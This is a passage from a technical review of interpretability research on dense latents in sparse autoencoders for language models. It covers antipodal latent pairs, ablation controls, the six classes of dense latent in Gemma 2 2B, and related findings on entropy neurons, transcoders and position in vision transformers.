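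However, the experiment covers only one layer, and that layer isn't typical. The last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle layers, and some kinds of dense latent occur only at the end of the model. A middle layer would probably give the same result, but Sun and colleagues didn't run the ablation there.

### One coordinate, two latents

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative, so one latent can only add a positive multiple of its decoder vector. This is enough for a feature that is either present or absent, but not for a coordinate that can be positive or negative. To reconstruct a signed coordinate $c$ along a direction $v$, the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign:

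$$f_+ = \max(c, 0), \qquad f_- = \max(-c, 0), \qquad c\,v = f_+\,v + f_-\,(-v).$$

If $c$ is 2, only the positive latent fires, with an activation of 2. If $c$ is −1.5, only the negative latent fires, with an activation of 1.5, and its decoder vector $-v$ gives the coordinate the right sign. The encoder vectors must also point in opposite directions, since each latent has to fire only when the other does not.

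Between them, the two latents fire on most tokens. If $c$ follows a standard normal distribution and each latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds 0.5, then each fires on about 31% of tokens, which is enough to make both dense. One or the other fires on about 62% of tokens.

To measure how common such pairs are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\big(w_i, w_j\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(v_i, v_j\big),$$

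where $w$ is a latent's encoder vector and $v$ its decoder vector. The score compares the latent with every other latent in the dictionary and keeps the largest product. If the best partner has an encoder cosine of −0.97 and a decoder cosine of −0.98, the score is (−0.97) × (−0.98), or about 0.95.

Multiplying the cosines means that a high score needs a close match in both vectors, but it also discards the sign:

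| Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Product | Relation between the two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.95 | Antipodal pair |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Near-duplicates |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Same encoder direction, unrelated decoder vectors |

The score therefore doesn't distinguish an antipodal pair from two copies of the same latent. Copies would suggest a fault in the autoencoder, because it would be using two latents where one is enough, whereas an antipodal pair is the most efficient way to represent a signed coordinate with non-negative activations. Sun and colleagues ruled out copies by finding, for each latent, the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine that were furthest from zero. The score approached 1 only when both were close to −1.

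The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder for an earlier layer of Gemma, so the trend doesn't depend on one sparsity rule or one model.

The workshop version adds that the two latents in a pair never fire together. This mostly follows from the geometry. If the encoder vectors are exact opposites, the two pre-activations add up to the sum of the biases for any input, so both can be positive only if that sum is positive.

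Pairing also means that the number of dense latents overstates the number of dense directions. Based on percentages from Sun and colleagues, the Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 25 has roughly 105 dense latents. If all of them were in pairs, they would represent only about 50 signed coordinates. An autoencoder that allowed negative activations could represent each coordinate with a single latent, so the pairing comes from the autoencoder even if the coordinates come from the model.

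### Training time and random seeds

In the autoencoders from the ablation experiment, the number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps. Dense latents are therefore unlikely to be a passing stage of training or a product of noise late in the run. They could still be an artifact, though. If the loss rewarded frequent latents for some reason unrelated to the model, dense latents could also appear early and persist.

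The results on random seeds are more informative. According to the workshop version, autoencoders trained from different seeds had different dense latents, but these latents spanned largely the same subspace.

Latents of all densities, not just dense ones, often change from seed to seed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained from different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and found that only 53% of latents had a close match. The stability of the dense subspace is more informative, since it suggests that the seed affects how an autoencoder divides up the subspace but not where it lies.

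Sparsity does not determine which axes an autoencoder learns for coordinates that are always active. Suppose the model has two signed coordinates that both vary on every token, and on one token their values are 3 and 1. An autoencoder whose axes match these coordinates needs two latents to reconstruct the token. If its axes lie at 45 degrees to them, the values become about 2.83 and −1.41, and it still needs two latents to reconstruct the token exactly. Both dictionaries are equally sparse, so the starting weights can determine which one training produces.

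If the coordinates are instead sparse, with values such as 3 and 0, the matching axes need one active latent. The rotated axes need two, with values of about 2.12 and −2.12 before each axis is split into a positive and a negative latent. Training an autoencoder to keep few latents active therefore favors the matching axes if many tokens look like this. Sparsity can thus identify the directions of features that are usually absent, but it does little to identify the directions of features that are nearly always present.

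Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in synthetic data. When the true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, autoencoders recovered the subspace, but their individual latents differed between seeds. This result is only indirectly relevant to dense latents, because the unstable latents in real language models were mostly rare ones.

Sun and colleagues concede that the directions their dense latents learn may span the model's true dense directions without aligning with them, because dense latents often fire together. They mention latents that track the distance from the last full stop or the last line break, which are hard to tell apart and may each mix two related features. The reader who objected to the frequency penalty in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* raised much the same possibility.

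Inspecting dense latents one at a time can be misleading because a single latent may mix two coordinates. Its firing pattern may then look meaningless even though both coordinates are easy to describe, and changing its activation would disturb both.

### Did the control remove as much variance?

The ablation shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses each dense latent, or even the dense subspace as a whole. The autoencoder could learn dense latents in that subspace just because the activations vary a lot within it.

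The control matched the number of latents, but not necessarily the variance removed. A latent that fires with a constant strength $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens contributes a variance of $a^2 p(1-p)$ along its direction. This is $0.24a^2$ at a density of 40% and about $0.005a^2$ at 0.5%, so the rarer latent would have to fire about seven times as strongly to contribute as much. These figures are only a rough guide, because removing a direction also removes whatever other latents contribute along it. Still, the dense ablation probably removed much more variance than the control. Sun and colleagues don't report how much variance either ablation removed.

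Other findings support the same conclusion. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that dense latents align with the residual stream's principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues qualify this in the later paper, where they find that one antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, but that the other dense latents don't lie mainly within the top five components.

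The results Sun and colleagues observed would also fit an autoencoder that forms dense latents along any direction with enough variance, whether or not the model uses that direction. Removing the dense subspace would remove the high-variance directions, while the control would leave most of their variance in place. New dense latents would then form only if some of the remaining directions also stood out from the rest in variance.

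A control matched on variance would help to separate these explanations. It would remove the directions of non-dense latents until the activations had lost as much variance as in the dense ablation, then train a new autoencoder on what remained. If many dense latents still formed, the loss of variance alone could not explain the original result. The case for special dense directions would be much weaker if almost none formed.

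### A mean that the bias has not absorbed

Some dense latents may reconstruct a constant. In their work on dead latents, Simon and colleagues showed that an autoencoder's shared bias can be slow to match a large average activation, and live latents then fire on every input to make up the difference.

Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction as the decoder bias, or nearly the opposite direction. The workshop version describes this alignment as unique to dense latents. We would expect it if these latents were correcting the bias, by adding to it where it is too small or subtracting from it where it is too large. Another possible explanation, which is less troubling, is that the model varies a useful signal along the same direction as its average activation.

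The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it sets the whole coordinate to zero, which removes both the coordinate's average and its variation from token to token.

Antipodal pairs provide some evidence here. Suppose a coordinate still has an average of $m$ after the autoencoder subtracts its bias, and varies around that average with a standard deviation of $s$. If the variation is normal and the thresholds are zero, the two latents have these densities:

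| $m/s$ | Positive latent fires on | Negative latent fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large leftover mean produces one latent that is almost always on and a partner that hardly ever fires. Sun and colleagues found many pairs in which both latents are dense. A leftover mean can't explain those pairs, because the coordinate they represent has to change sign often for both latents to be dense. It is still a plausible explanation for latents that fire on nearly every token, particularly if they align with the bias.

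One could test this by subtracting only the mean along the dense directions, leaving the variation in place, and then retraining the autoencoder. If the same dense latents came back, a leftover mean could not be their cause.

### Blends of sparse features

A latent can be dense even if every feature behind it is sparse. Suppose 50 features each occur independently on 1% of tokens, and all have a small component along the same direction. A latent that responds to this shared component would fire whenever at least one of the features is present, or on $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of tokens. Its activating examples would have little in common, so a researcher would probably call it uninterpretable.

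Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this kind, and describe telling them apart from true dense features as an open problem. The ablation doesn't separate the two, because removing the shared direction would eliminate the blended latent too, and the new autoencoder could then represent what remains of the 50 features with sparse latents.

Antipodal pairing is some evidence against dense latents being blends of sparse features, since features that are only present or absent don't obviously require a latent for the opposite direction. But two groups of sparse features could have opposite components along the same line, and the autoencoder might then learn a dense latent for each group.

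A larger dictionary has more room to represent sparse features separately, so a latent that blends several of them should tend to split as the dictionary grows. Sun and colleagues still found dense latents after doubling the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents. The pair aligned with the first principal component also persisted across other dictionary sizes and values of L0. But doubling is a fairly weak test if the model represents millions of features.

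### The autoencoder's share

The training settings affect how many dense latents there are, even if the activations determine where they form. The clearest evidence is that Gao and colleagues found dense solutions for GPT-2 small at large values of $k$. They detected these solutions by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents, a number chosen to match the dimension of the activations.

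The reconstruction error also depended much less on dictionary size at $k = 512$. This is consistent with the autoencoder using a fixed set of latents as axes, since adding more dictionary entries would then help little. The language model and its activations were the same as at smaller $k$, so the extra dense latents must have come from the choice of $k$.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an even more extreme case, a JumpReLU autoencoder for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of latents fired more than 90% of the time. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, at least 1,500 would then be active on an average token. The paper calls such cases pathological and presents this one as the most extreme among the autoencoders it evaluated.

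The subspace ablation would reveal little about autoencoders like these. It is informative for Gemma 2 2B because about 105 dense latents can span at most 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, leaving over 95% of the space for new ones to form in. In GPT-2 small at $k = 512$, the 768 densest latents could span all 768 dimensions. Removing their subspace would then leave no activations to train on, so the absence of new dense latents would not be evidence for either explanation.

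## What do dense latents encode?

The dense latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B depend on directions already present in the model's activations. To find out what these directions represent, Sun and colleagues studied the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the model's residual stream, which cover every layer and have about 16,000 latents each. They identified six classes of dense latent and devised an automated test for each.

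| Class | What a latent must do to pass | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Have a rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from a text boundary | Correlation |
| Context-binding | Shift the topic of generated text in the intended direction in over 75% of the cases where it shifts | Intervention |
| Nullspace | Have more than 0.2 of its encoder vector's length in ten directions that barely affect token choice | Geometry, plus an intervention on some latents |
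| Alphabet | Raise or lower most strongly a set of 100 tokens, at least 90 of which start with the same character | Weights |
| Meaningful-word | Fire in a pattern that word class predicts with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Correlation |
| PCA | Have a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Geometry |

The cut-offs are reasonable for an overview, and Sun and colleagues don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passes two tests, they assign it to the class whose test they trust more. They have the most confidence in the test for position relative to the start of the text, and the least in the PCA test.

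### Position in the text

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and computed the dot product of each token's activation vector with each dense latent's decoder vector. They compared these products with the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. These distances stand in for position within a sentence, a paragraph and the whole context.

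They set the cut-off at 0.4 because each comparison produced a few latents with much higher correlations than the rest. This is still a modest requirement, since at a rank correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for only 16% of the variation in the tokens' ranks along the latent's direction.

In layer 5, for example, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences and latent 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs. Adding line breaks that only changed the formatting did not affect latent 8680, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks, for which distance from the last line break is only a rough proxy.

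Tracking position on every token helps a model make predictions. For instance, the length of the sentence so far helps it predict a full stop. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model stores this information in a consistent direction, which the autoencoder then learns.

But the test can't show that the model uses the direction to track position. Language models usually predict later tokens better because they have more preceding text, so a direction that tracked the model's confidence would also correlate with distance from the start. The test also includes tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, because Sun and colleagues suspected that the direction encodes position even below the firing threshold. A latent can therefore pass even if its firings follow position less closely.

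### The current topic

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for long runs of tokens, and the two latents of an antipodal pair often alternate as the text changes topic. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are one such pair. In one document they separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separate healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot whose contents depend on the document. The direction would indicate which of the document's ideas is currently active, without having a fixed meaning of its own. They tested this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes:

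1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a document and recorded the phrases on which each latent of the pair fired for five or more tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text, and a second language model judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. The model wrote two more continuations, one steered towards each latent. For each, they removed the pair's direction from the last token's activations, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the document.
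4. They counted how often the judgement changed, and what share of the changes matched the steering.

If steering only disrupted the text, about half of the changes would match. For one pair in layer 12, 76.5% of the changes matched, and for one in layer 13, 81.5% did. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 changes. If the changes are independent, fewer than one in a thousand such pairs would exceed 75% by chance.

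When the judging was repeated with phrases from other documents, the share of unclear judgements for the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, rose from about 2–5% to 53–80%. A direction with one fixed, recognisable meaning should have been easier to identify across documents.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Any continuation of an article about a casino will resemble phrases from the same article more than phrases about healthcare, so the share of unclear judgements would probably rise for almost any latent. The changes in step 4 are better evidence because both sets of phrases come from the same document.

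Even those changes don't establish that the pair binds to specific topics. The direction could have a general meaning, such as "the main subject rather than the background", and the specific subject would still come from the document. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such an abstract feature is hard to rule out.

Either explanation would make these latents score badly on ordinary interpretability tests, which require one description that works across many documents. When the judging model described latent 7541 from five examples in one document, its descriptions were often specific, and one named the band Greta Van Fleet. Its descriptions were vague, such as lists of related items, when the examples came from five different documents. Some of the low scores that Smith and colleagues found for frequent latents could have the same cause.

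### Directions that barely affect token choice

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition of $W_U$ finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and ranks them by how strongly they affect these scores. The lowest-ranked directions barely change any score, so together they are almost a null space, a set of directions that have no effect on the scores. Sun and colleagues cite Nicola Cancedda's earlier finding that these directions nevertheless account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length.

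They expected some dense latents to reconstruct this part of the residual stream. For each latent, they measured the fraction of its encoder vector's length that lies in the bottom ten directions:

$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{\|U_{10}^{\top} w_i\|}{\|w_i\|},$$

where the columns of $U_{10}$ are the ten directions and $w_i$ is the encoder vector. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all latents had an $\alpha_{10}$ above 0.2. Of these, 75% were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. In the dictionary as a whole, less than 1% of latents are dense, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce.

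A latent can still pass when most of its encoder vector lies outside the ten directions. A vector with an $\alpha_{10}$ of 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length in those directions, because squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions. A random vector in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have an $\alpha_{10}$ of about 0.07.

#### How an ignored direction can change the output

A direction that the unembedding ignores can still affect the output through RMSNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size just before the unembedding. If the model adds a large component in an ignored direction, the vector gets longer, so RMSNorm shrinks everything else and the token scores move closer together.

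Suppose two tokens are the only plausible candidates and their scores differ by 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. An ignored component that doubles the vector's length halves the difference to 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens, rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

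Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens of web text by removing the information along individual latents' decoder directions. They compared latents with an $\alpha_{10}$ above 0.3, one from each antipodal pair, with 50 random latents. Removing the directions of some nullspace latents changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than removing those of the random latents did. Removing the direction of latent 14325 had the largest effect, which was to lower the entropy. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner, 13748, also correlated strongly with the entropy.

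They then repeated the removal with the RMSNorm scaling frozen, so that shortening the vector no longer enlarged the other components. The effect on entropy became much smaller, as expected if most of it comes from the rescaling. This is the most direct evidence for any of the six classes that a dense latent's direction has a particular function in the model.

It applies to only one pair, though. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some may be involved in attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Random latents are also a weak control, because most are rare and removing them changes little on an average token. A better control would have been dense latents outside the null space with activations of similar size.

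### The first letter of the next token

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found them by multiplying each latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the latent's direct effect on every token's score. At layer 25, they identified 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 were dense, or a fifth of the layer's dense latents.

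Some latents affect tokens that begin with particular letters. The broadest affect short tokens that share only their first letter. A latent for R, for example, fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Narrower ones include a latent for tokens beginning with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range in breadth to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a general feature into more specific ones.

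No further layers follow these latents, so their weights are a good guide to how they affect the output, but not to when they fire. The dense latents for C, D, I, M, R, T and U each fire on 11–16% of tokens, and their densities add up to 99%. If each one fired only when the next token began with its letter, nearly every token would begin with one of these seven letters. The latents must therefore often fire when the next token begins with something else, perhaps because the letter is only possible or because the latent is lowering its tokens' scores.

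These latents could also be blends of sparse features. Directions that predict individual words beginning with R would all raise the scores of tokens beginning with R, so the test can't distinguish a blend of them from a single "starts with R" feature that the model uses as a unit.

### Content words and the largest component

In early layers, many dense latents fire mainly on words that carry meaning of their own. Sun and colleagues recorded when dense latents fired on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with every word labeled by part of speech. They measured how well these labels predicted the firings.

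No single part of speech predicted well enough when a dense latent fires. Grouping nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words" worked better, with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of about 0.8 for many early dense latents. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, AUC is the average of the share of firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of tokens without a firing that are not meaningful words.

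An AUC of 0.8 allows many exceptions. If a latent fires on 40% of tokens, 80% of those tokens are meaningful words, and 80% of the remaining tokens are not, the latent still misses about 27% of the meaningful words. The grouping also came after narrower categories had failed, so it may only approximate what these latents respond to. In layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words heavy in meaning, while its antipodal partner fires on function words such as "the" and "in". But the partner also fires on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful words.

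The sixth class contains the antipodal pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. A latent belongs to this class if its cosine similarity with the component exceeds 0.75, so more than 56% of its vector's squared length lies along the component. These latents account for some of the variance, but Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret them. The model may vary a useful signal along this direction, or several unrelated signals may contribute to it.

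### How the classes change across layers

The six classes appear at different depths. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and latents for meaningful words are common in the first few layers. Context-binding latents occur in the middle of the model, and dense alphabet latents occur only at the end. Latents that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout.

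Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. For each pair of layers, they computed the median principal angle, which is near 0° when two subspaces share most of their directions and near 90° when they share almost none. The subspaces were similar to each other within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but changed between these two ranges. The subspaces in the last few layers differed from all earlier ones. For random non-dense latents, the angle was near 90° between every pair of layers.

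Some of this stability is expected, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction written early stays there unless a later layer overwrites it. The two changes are more informative, because they suggest that the model replaces much of its dense information between layers 4 and 10, and again just before the output.

The fraction of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Nullspace and alphabet latents probably explain much of the rise. At layer 25 they make up to 60% of the roughly 105 dense latents, depending on how many belong to both classes. Nullspace latents relate directly to how confident the model's prediction is, and alphabet latents to which tokens it makes more likely. The model has to determine both for every token, so it uses the corresponding directions nearly all the time.

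A smaller rise occurs in layers 0–4, but only among latents just above the 5% or 10% cut-off. Most of these latents respond to parts of speech. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to variation between training runs, since it disappears at cut-offs of 20% and 30%.

### Similar signals in other models

Work on individual neurons found some of the same signals before anyone classified dense latents. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that track position and others that affect entropy. The entropy neurons have large weights, but their output is mostly perpendicular to the unembedding directions, so they have little direct effect on token scores. Because these neurons were found without an autoencoder, they are evidence that such signals exist in the model itself.

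*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found final-layer neurons that write mainly to the near-null space in several model families, including GPT-2, LLaMA 2, Pythia, Phi-2 and first-generation Gemma, though the effect was weaker in Pythia and Gemma. When the researchers capped the activation of LLaMA 2 7B's strongest entropy neuron at its average, the model became more confident. Its loss fell on tokens it predicted correctly but rose on those it got wrong. The neuron therefore seems to lower the model's confidence, which reduces loss when its top prediction is wrong. Three of the researchers also worked on the dense-latent paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

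#### The densest latents in a transcoder

In an April 2025 note for Anthropic, Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder for one of the company's Claude models. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

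Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten latents. The densest latent responds to content words, and others to newlines and commas. Another two distinguish places where a sentence is unlikely to end from places where a sentence or clause might end. Chen and Batson were somewhat surprised to find interpretable dense latents, because a dictionary of 30 million latents should have plenty of room to split them into sparser ones. They suspect the other four have interpretable roles too.

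The content-word latent most clearly matches the results for Gemma, especially since it is also in the early layers. Chen and Batson compared it with two latents for phrase-level meaning that Sun and colleagues had reported, and found no clear counterparts for the other latents. The sentence-ending latents at least fit the argument that a model needs to track its position in a sentence.

Unlike the dense latents in Gemma, those in the transcoder did not form antipodal pairs. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had similar output directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.5. Even the two sentence-ending latents, which have almost opposite meanings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that we have no reason to expect the same geometry. An autoencoder needs two opposite latents to rebuild a signed coordinate, but a transcoder's latents represent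 operations, which need not have opposites.

The note is informal, and its interpretations are based on reading the texts that activate each latent. It is useful because a different team, using a different model and method, also found interpretable dense latents.

#### Position in vision models

Recent work on images provides causal evidence that is missing for the position latents in Gemma. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied models that divide an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. They trained autoencoders on four models that add a learned position vector to every patch, and looked for latents that respond to particular rows or columns.

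In one model, 20 of the 3,840 latents passed the test, ten for rows and ten for columns. In each group, nine latents each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these bands covered the grid in order. Switching off all 20 latents reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%. Switching off 20 random latents reduced it only to 99.1%.

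Mannes and colleagues then moved the position latents' activations between patches without changing the image. The models' image classification accuracy fell by 24–31 percentage points, so the models use the position information.

These latents are not necessarily dense. One that fired on every patch in a single row and nowhere else would have a density of 7%, and one that covered two rows would have 14%. They also divide position into bands, whereas the position latents in Gemma vary continuously.

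The two kinds of model also receive position information differently. Gemma uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares instead of adding a position vector. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable latents in vision models with rotary encoding, although a linear classifier could still predict a patch's row and column, most accurately near the edges of the image. They concluded that these models derive absolute position from the edges. Full stops, paragraph breaks and the start of the text might give Gemma similar reference points, but nobody has tested this.

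### What the classes leave out

Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. The share covered by their classes must also vary between layers, since nullspace and alphabet latents alone could make up 60% of dense latents at layer 25. Even there, classifying a latent does not always explain it, because many nullspace latents have no known function.

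The classification comes mainly from JumpReLU autoencoders for one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level per layer. Antipodal pairs also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK autoencoders, but Sun and colleagues did not run all six tests in those settings. There may be other classes, since *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions dense latents that fire on numeric data and fit none of the six.

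Testing latents individually may miss some of what they encode, because a dense latent can mix several of the model's features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty has trouble separating two features if they point in similar directions and at least one of them is always present. Gemma Scope's autoencoders use a different penalty, so this result applies to them only by analogy. But if two position signals in Gemma were mixed in this way, each latent might correlate only weakly with each signal and fail both tests.

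One could avoid this problem by searching the whole dense subspace for the direction that best predicts distance from the last full stop, and then testing whether the model uses it. The test would exchange values along this direction between positions, as in the vision experiment, giving a token near the start of a sentence the value of a token near the end and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model uses the direction to track sentence length, the probability of a full stop should rise.
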